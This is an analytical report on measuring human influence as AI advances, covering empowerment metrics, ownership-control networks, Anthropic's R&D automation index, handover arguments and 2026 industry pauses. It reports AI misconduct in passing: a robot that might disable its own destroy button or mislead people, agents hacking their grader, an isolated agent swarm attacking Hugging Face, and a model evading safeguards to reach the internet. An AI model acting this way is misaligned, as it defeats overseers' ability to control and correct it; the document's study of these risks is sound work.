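Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, connect the measure to goals. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they object that the older measure has no clear link to people's ability to get what they might want, which is a large part of what power means. Their own measure for one person is

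W = log₂ of the sum of V(g)² over all possible goals g

where V(g) is her chance of reaching goal g if she tries. Squaring the chances rewards reliable options. If she can reach either of two goals for certain, W is 1 bit. If she has an even chance of reaching any of four goals, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, and W is zero.

The measure also allows for human error. People pick the wrong option more often as the list of options grows, so beyond some length, adding options reduces their measured power. In one of the cases that Heitzig and Potham analyse, the length that gives the most power is e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably someone picks the option she wants. If β is 3, that length is about 19 options.

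The combined score is the sum of −2^(−W) over everyone, and a total closer to zero is better. Leaving out a further adjustment for changes over time does not affect the comparison here.

| | First person | Second person | Average | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 |
| After | 0 bits | 10 bits | 5 bits | −1.001 |

The average rises fivefold, but the total falls slightly, because the first person has lost her last choice between two things. No gain to the second person could make up for that loss.

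Heitzig and Potham designed the measure as a goal for AI systems to pursue, and tested it in a small simulated world. A robot shared a grid with one simulated human, who could not get past a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step aside, without knowing where the human wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a robot with this goal might disable its own destroy button, because people would lose power without its help. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if the false beliefs helped those people reach their goals.

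The measure adds up only people's power, which limits its use for detecting gradual disempowerment. It could detect an absolute loss of power but might entirely miss a loss relative to AI systems. For example, the total would improve if people's options doubled while those of AI systems grew a thousandfold.

It also measures each person separately, averaging over what everyone else might want. If 80 million people vote between two parties, each equally likely to choose either, a single voter has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of deciding the result. If the government began ignoring elections, that chance would fall to zero and her W would barely change, even though the W of the electorate as a whole would drop from 1 bit to zero. Since disempowerment in Kulveit's sense is collective, researchers would need to apply such measures to groups as well as individuals.

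### Following control through ownership

Data about real institutions are easier to find for companies, because many of them have to disclose who owns their shares. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, used such data to estimate who could control the world's transnational companies. In their simplest model, whoever owns more than half of a company controls all of it, and other owners control none. The control that owner i holds is then

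control of i = sum over companies j of C(i, j) × (revenue of j + control of j)

where C(i, j) is 1 if i controls company j and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a family owns 60% of a holding company with revenue of 10, and the holding company owns 60% of a manufacturer with revenue of 100. The family has a claim on only 36% of the manufacturer's profits (0.6 × 0.6), but it can decide what both companies do, so it controls their combined revenue of 110. Through a long enough chain of majority stakes, someone with a small claim on profits can control a large amount of revenue.

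When companies own shares in one another in a circle, the formula counts the same revenue repeatedly. Vitali and colleagues developed a correction and applied it to 43,060 transnational companies in a 2007 database. They traced the companies' owners and subsidiaries to build a network of about 600,000 companies and shareholders joined by a million ownership ties. Just 737 shareholders, 0.61% of the total, held 80% of the control over the companies' revenue. Revenue was less concentrated, with the top 4.35% of companies by revenue accounting for 80% of it.

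A core of 147 companies, three quarters of them financial, held nearly 40% of the control. Through their stakes in one another, these companies also had almost full control over themselves. This resembles the case in which companies mostly own each other and no outside owner can direct them. But the companies had managers who could have made different decisions, so the ownership pattern alone does not show that nobody was in charge.

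The results stayed much the same under two other models that left minority shareholders some control. But all three models estimate control from shareholdings, and Vitali and colleagues acknowledge the argument that financial institutions generally don't buy shares to control companies. They reply that there is evidence that some do, and that the top holders at least could. They also know of no study showing that the core had ever acted together. Many of these institutions hold shares for clients, whose interests limit how the institutions can use them. Control of this kind also offers little protection. Lehman Brothers was among the 50 largest holders in the 2007 data and went bankrupt the next year.

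So the network shows who could win a shareholder vote, which is closer to formal control than to effective control. The network would not change if the managers of every fund in the core let one AI system decide their votes.

### Changing a person, a role or a rule

Researchers can look for effective control by changing one part of a system and seeing what else changes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a mathematical treatment of such interventions. In his notation, P(paid | reader present) is the share of insurance claims paid among those that somebody happened to read, while P(paid | do(reader present)) is the share that would be paid if a researcher arranged for somebody to read them. The first can mislead, because companies may send only doubtful claims to a reader. The reader's average effect is

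P(paid | do(reader present)) − P(paid | do(reader absent))

An average effect can hide influence. If a reader turns ten refusals into payments and ten payments into refusals, the average effect is zero, although twenty people got a different answer. It is often better to count the individual decisions that change.

Suppose an insurer's AI system recommends whether to pay each claim, and a reviewer approves or overrules the recommendation. Both follow a rule about evidence that head office wrote. To measure influence, researchers could rerun the process on 1,000 old claims, making one change at a time.

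| What the researchers change | Claims with a different result |
|---|---|
| The person: a colleague replaces the reader | 5 |
| The role: nobody reads the claims | 20 |
| The advice: the reader does not see the AI's recommendation | 150 |
| The rule: claimants need less evidence | 300 |

The insurer's records would show only that the reader agrees with the AI system 98% of the time. The third row suggests that seeing its recommendation often leads her to agree, since she would decide many more claims differently without it. It hardly matters who the reader is, and her role matters only a little more. Most of the influence lies with whoever can change the rule. That might be head office, or nobody if the insurer would lose its customers by asking for more evidence than its rivals do.

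This is the most direct way to measure influence, but the results may not hold on a larger scale. An experiment inside one company would not show what happens when the rules also change for all its rivals, which is what matters in a robust agent-agnostic process. Researchers also cannot rerun a country's history under different rules to compare the outcomes. They can sometimes use ordinary records instead, as Salge and colleagues explain, but only if they can rule out a common cause and any influence in the opposite direction. For example, if a shareholder and her AI adviser read the same news, they may agree without either influencing the other.

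### What the proposed indicators would miss

Since nobody can calculate these quantities for a whole society, Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that statisticians could collect more easily. They admit that we lack an outside reference point for judging how well many of these systems serve people.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output as well as labour's share of income, with AI treated as a category separate from labour and capital. But national accounts value work at its price, so cheap AI could do most of a country's work and still account for a small share of its output. For example, if an AI system drafts 1,000 contracts for £1 each and a lawyer charges £49,000 to check them, the AI system accounts for 2% of the output. If its price fell by half, its share would fall to about 1%, even though it did the same work.

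The share of decisions that companies make without human review is a more direct measure of influence, but it depends on what counts as a decision and what counts as review. A company could report one decision to launch a product or the 5,000 small ones that went into it, and a person can approve a page without reading it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the main limit on how fast Anthropic can use the code its AI produces. Slow review can be a good sign, because it means the reviewers can still hold up the work, but it also gives the company a reason to do without them.

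Kulveit and colleagues would use the complexity of legislation to judge whether people can still understand the laws they live under. But tax law was already lengthy before AI existed, and a short law can be hard to apply if it gives officials wide discretion. AI could also write more complicated laws while explaining them better. Researchers could test understanding more directly by giving citizens realistic cases, asking how the law applies, and comparing their answers with what courts decide. They could do this with and without an AI assistant. If people did well only with the assistant, their understanding would depend on whoever ran it.

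### How much of its own research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of this kind, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research its own AI does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

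Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where people direct the AI closely, but none had reached AL5.

Outsiders could not easily have produced these figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public tests of AI systems, can show how much those systems speed up AI development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including messages between staff, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

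Using Claude makes it practical to rate so many tasks, but the two models may share the same mistakes. If Claude tends to overrate AI's role whenever a record mentions an AI agent, the second model's check may miss the error. Anthropic (2026) used a similar method for its *Economic Index*, asking Claude how much autonomy users had given it. Independent raters could check a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. If they moved a quarter of the "leads" tasks down a level and none up, the 26% would fall to about 20%.

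A consistent rating error would matter less for the trend, provided the same model always did the rating. A newer model might judge the same records differently, so Anthropic would need to re-rate some old tasks each time it changed the rating model. The size of the rise also depends on where AL4 begins. If many tasks were just below that level in February, a small change in how people worked could have moved a large share of them into AL4.

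Even a perfectly accurate index would measure how people and AI divide the work, not who influences the result. A researcher who supervises fifty AI agents may have more influence over her project than when she wrote every line herself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not show that people are disempowered. People may still be able to decide, to replace the systems they use, and to revise the whole arrangement. Finding out whether this is true at Anthropic would require knowing how often a supervisor's intervention changed a result, and whether those results were important.

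The other figures Anthropic released come closer to this. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Software checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a person.

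People therefore see hardly any individual actions through this monitoring system, but they may still control the agents through the rules that the software enforces. The blocking rate doesn't show whether they do, because it could be low either because the agents behave well or because the software misses bad behaviour. To find out which, Anthropic could plant harmful actions in a safe test environment and count how many the software blocked. It could also tighten a rule and see whether the agents' work changed as its staff intended.

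Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to its employees'. Repeating Claude's ratings would be useful, but the evaluators would learn more about influence by watching what happens when staff and AI agents disagree.

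### What a useful set of measures would need

Anyone measuring influence should specify whose influence they are measuring and over which outcome. Anthropic's supervisors, its shareholders and the public could have different amounts of influence over the same model. The measure should also cover groups, because people have some kinds of influence only when they act together.

A measure of influence should record how much people must give up to get their way. Suppose a board can overrule its AI chief executive this year by giving up 1% of the company's profits. If overruling it on a similar matter later costs half the company's value, the directors have lost much of their influence, even though their formal powers are the same. Asking only whether people could change a decision would miss this loss, so the measure should count how many decisions they could change for a given sacrifice.

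A single number is unlikely to be enough to measure influence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that there is no agreed scale for either the capability of AI systems or people's capacity to control them, so the difference between the two has no clear meaning. An average can also hide the loss that matters most, as it did when one person gained 9 bits and another lost her last choice. It would be better to publish separate figures for the economy, the state and culture, and to look for cases where a fall in one precedes a fall in another.

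Organisations may also adapt to the measures others apply to them. If a law required people to review 90% of a bank's lending decisions, the bank could hire staff to click "approve". Inspectors could guard against this by slipping in applications with deliberate errors and counting how many the reviewers caught. They would have to vary the errors so that the bank could not train its staff to find only the kinds inspectors used.

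The measurements should also start while people still have most of their influence, because nobody will be able to reconstruct a reliable baseline later. A ministry could begin with one benefit, asking its staff each year to change who qualifies, against the advice of its AI system, and recording how long the change takes and what it costs. If the change took a month this year and eleven months in 2031, ministers would have lost influence even though they got their way both times.

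## What is worth preserving, and which remedies fit

A minister who needs eleven months to change a benefit has less influence than before, but the people who receive the benefit may be better off than ever. Whether her loss matters depends on what people want influence for. "Human influence" can mean each person's say over their own life, each person's share in collective decisions, or humanity's joint ability to change course. People also use the phrase loosely to mean how well human lives go, which is welfare rather than influence.

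### Four things that can come apart

In 1970, an unmarried Swiss woman lived in one of the world's richest countries and could choose her job and her flat, but she could not vote in a federal election. A conscript in a democracy can vote but cannot decide when to get up.

A single voter in a large state already has almost no influence on collective decisions. Hardly anyone minds, because voters together can still dismiss a government. An equal vote also matters apart from its effect on elections, because it is a sign that no citizen is another's subject.

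Humanity could keep its joint ability to change course even if nearly everyone lost their share of it. If thirty people controlled every army and every AI system, they could still redirect events, but everyone else would depend on them. Davidson expects roughly this outcome. In an arms race between democracies, by contrast, everyone may have a vote while the countries together can't stop the race. Someone who cared only about the joint ability would have to prefer the thirty rulers. Most people are reluctant to do so, which suggests that they value their own share too.

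People can have high welfare without any influence. Elon Musk thinks people will be "like pet Labradors" once AI far exceeds human intelligence (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). A well-kept Labrador has food, warmth and medical care, but it cannot dismiss an owner who stops providing them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks a cure for cancer in return for all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*), though some cancer patients would presumably accept that trade.

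People's collective control today is slow and imperfect, and easy to exaggerate. If a majority of citizens wanted one company to switch off a data centre, courts and property rights could delay them for years, and exist partly to do so. A large and determined majority could probably get a law passed. This limited control is the useful baseline for judging how much people could lose as AI advances.

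Even people who care only about welfare have a reason to protect people's collective ability to change course, because without it they could not restore welfare if it fell. But people can use that ability badly, for example by voting for a disastrous war. If AI systems would make better decisions, keeping humans in control might lead to avoidable deaths.

### Handing decisions to better decision-makers

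Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to aligned AI, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. He compares insisting that humans make decisions to letting a ten-year-old make big ones. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people or are what people would have wanted. He thinks a handover could even increase people's effective control, because they would achieve more of their aims.

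Mills describes the argument that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. She reports that some Anthropic employees have come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems in much the same way. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told her that this expectation was very common among AI safety researchers, though not all of them welcome it.

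Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting anything of the kind. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he points out that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions. He doubts the promise, but thinks people should refuse autocracy even if it were true, and he applies the same reasoning to government by AI. He treats automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, as a separate question, on which his views are mixed.

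The distinction is clear for a cancer drug but less clear inside a ministry, where one AI system might draft a bill, estimate its cost, summarise letters from the public and recommend a reply. Each of these is a task, and a minister still signs the bill. But if AI does all of them, she may have little left to decide. A rule against government by AI would not specify which of these tasks she should keep.

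Another reply to Davidson is that AI may make better decisions, but people must be able to notice and correct an error after the handover. Suppose a ministry makes 100 decisions a year and its staff get 10 of them wrong. An AI system would normally get 1 wrong, but a hidden fault could make it get 50 wrong. The table shows the expected number of wrong decisions over twenty years.

| Chance of a hidden fault | Staff decide | AI decides, with no way back | AI decides, and staff take over after two years if it is faulty |
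|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 118 | 46 |
| 25% | 200 | 265 | 85 |

In the first row, Davidson is right even if the handover is permanent, because refusing it would add about 80 wrong decisions. In the second, keeping the staff is better than a permanent handover, and a reversible handover is much better than both. Being able to take decisions back therefore matters most when people are unsure how well the system works.

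The last column holds only if somebody can recognise a wrong decision without relying on the AI system, the staff still know how to do the job, and the system's operators will obey an order to stop. Any of these conditions could fail after years of disuse. The comparison with a ten-year-old leaves out this risk, because relatives and courts can intervene if parents decide badly, and the child eventually takes over the decisions.

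Davidson might answer that strong evidence of deep alignment would make the fault very unlikely. But that evidence would come from before the handover, and the system would then face situations that nobody had tested. A well-aligned system would also presumably help people keep checking it if they wanted to. If it argued for ending the checks, that would be some reason to doubt its alignment. Davidson's argument is therefore a good reason to let AI make many decisions, but a weak reason to give up the means to reverse them. Keeping those means costs money, though, and competition tends to push organisations to cut whatever costs more than it earns.

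### Limits, taxes and shared capital

If competition pushes people out of decisions, a remedy has to take away the reward for removing them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI autonomy in some fields and restricting what AI systems may own. If a law required all forty insurers to have a person read each claim before refusing it, they would all bear the cost, so none would lose customers to a rival by complying. Such rules work best for activities that cannot move abroad, such as running a hospital or a port. A software company could run its agents from another country, and the country with the rule would lose the business and gain little protection.

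Limits on ownership by AI systems are easier to evade. An AI system could run a company through a human owner who signs whatever it proposes, much as Britain's tax authority acts in the king's name. Davidson also doubts that competition favours ownership by AI systems, so a ban might not address the main cause, though it would still give a judge somebody to hold to account.

Taxes on AI profits address lost wages. They protect people's welfare and much of their say over their own lives, because money lets them choose where and how to live. They do little for the other kinds of influence, and they can make citizens more dependent on the state. Companies can also move their profits abroad. Governments can cooperate against this, as more than 130 countries did in 2021 when they agreed on a minimum company tax of 15%, but the United States later negotiated an exemption for its own multinationals.

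Shared capital could protect people's influence as well as their income, because shares carry votes. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, but its managers cast the votes. A national fund could let citizens decide how it votes on a few large questions, such as whether the companies it partly owns may operate without human directors. This would fail if the fastest-growing AI companies stayed private, since the fund would then own a shrinking share of the economy.

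### Delegates and faster democracy

For decisions that are too numerous or too fast for people to follow, Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, develops a similar idea in his 2025 essay "Coasean Bargaining at Scale". The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people harmed by an activity and those who profit from it could reach an efficient deal overall. In practice, bargaining among thousands of people is usually too expensive.

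Suppose a company would gain £60,000 a year by flying delivery drones over 2,000 homes at night. The noise costs each household £25 a year, or £50,000 in total, so the company could compensate everyone and still profit. But if each household had to spend £15 worth of time negotiating, that would add £30,000 and there would be no deal. Delegates that negotiated for 10p a household would cost only £200. If the noise cost each household £40, or £80,000 in total, the delegates would turn the company down.

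The example assumes that the households have a right to silence. If the company had a right to fly, the households would have to pay it to stop, and poor ones might not be able to afford that. Delegates make bargaining easier, but they don't give people anything to bargain with, so they cannot replace the influence people lose when nobody needs their work. The company directors couldn't agree with their rivals to keep their meetings, and delegates might help them do so. Delegates could also fail if their loyalties were divided, for instance if the drone company's supplier had trained them.

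Faster democratic procedures are a more direct response to speed. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. AI could shorten some stages of these procedures. In a 2024 experiment by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, small groups in Britain discussed political questions, and an AI system wrote statements meant to win broad agreement. Participants preferred these to statements by human mediators 56% of the time. Officials would still have to act on what a group agreed.

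Quick decisions are more exposed to short-lived persuasion. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the change in people's opinions had faded some months later. A vote held within a week of a persuasion campaign would capture the change at its largest, while a later vote would be closer to what people still thought after it faded. It may be safer for a legislature to settle the principle slowly and let an agency adjust the details, provided the agency has experts who don't depend on the companies it regulates.

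### Designing whole populations of agents

None of these measures deals with what many AI agents do together when each seems harmless alone. In "Distributional AGI Safety" (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues consider that general intelligence may first appear in a network of narrower agents that divide work among themselves. They propose that such agents trade in markets partly or wholly sealed off from the human economy, with audits, reputations and human oversight. The operator of such a market could also halt trading, as the exchange did for five seconds during the Flash Crash.

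The seal might not hold. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Even if the market worked as intended, whoever ran it could gain a great deal of power.

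Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in "Full-Stack Alignment" (2025) and propose aligning AI systems and institutions together. They argue that institutions need richer descriptions of what people value, because choices and votes don't separate lasting values from passing wishes. A man may scroll through videos every night and wish he read to his children instead. An institution that could tell the difference might protect culture as well as the economy. But somebody would have to decide which of his wishes counted as his values, and critics accused Lukes of paternalism for a similar claim about people's real interests.

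### Restraint among rivals in 2026

Most of these remedies require rivals to accept limits at the same time. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One would expect this from the argument from competition, since a company that stops alone may lose its place to another. The change shows how Anthropic judged the pressure, but not whether it judged correctly. The sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls a later pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, and argues that Anthropic would never have to keep it.

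In July, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" gave the idea of a slower pace a name that Amodei later adopted. A letter can show that people share an opinion, but signing one doesn't commit any company to anything.

The pauses that followed involved real sacrifices. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic wrote at the end of the month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training again in September after a model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. These cases show that a company can stop despite competition. But each company was fixing its own systems after something had gone wrong, which a selfish company might also do without any agreement with its competitors,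 just as a chemical plant closes after a leak.

Amodei did seek agreement in his September proposal. He called for outside evaluators with access similar to employees', common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, because the other steps depended on others. Competition law also makes some coordination among competitors difficult. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

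OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give evaluators full access, though no law required it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how good practices can spread this way. He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in it. Here competition favours restraint, much as customers who insisted on human readers would reward insurers that employed them. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. He also warns that job candidates may praise a practice just to fit in.

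On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary safety commitments. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord shows that a government can get fierce rivals to accept the same timetable. It is weaker evidence that they would give up an advantage, because a company can appoint an auditor and still develop AI as fast as before.

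Anthropic came closer to a sacrifice on 30 November, when it announced that it was postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require every leading developer to wait much longer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, with an exception for safety work.

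The difference between the two waiting periods helps explain why he wants a law. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and each wait delays the next model by its full length. In 840 days, a company that never waited would finish seven models. One that waited 14 days each time would finish six, and one that waited 90 days would finish four. The real effect would be smaller, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait. Still, a company might accept the shorter wait on its own, but with the longer one it could lose its lead unless its rivals waited too.

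Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Outsiders never saw the original date, Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough, and it released new models in September and November as usual. Its share prospectus had already mentioned a delay in October. But the prospectus is also evidence that the delay is real, since misleading investors carries legal risks. Embedded evaluators could settle such doubts if they could see the training schedule and were free to publish their findings.

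Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger the public. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, also proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but it credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. An agreement among a few companies could slow the race but also give those companies more control over everyone else. To reduce that risk, legislators would have to set the limits in public and keep the power to change them.

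Nearly all this restraint concerned AI systems that might escape control or help someone do harm. Amodei has also written that it may make sense to slow some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt, but these pauses had other purposes. A company whose agents break into another firm has an obvious reason to stop, but the directors in the imaginary company had no such warning, because their AI chief executive was doing what they had told it to.
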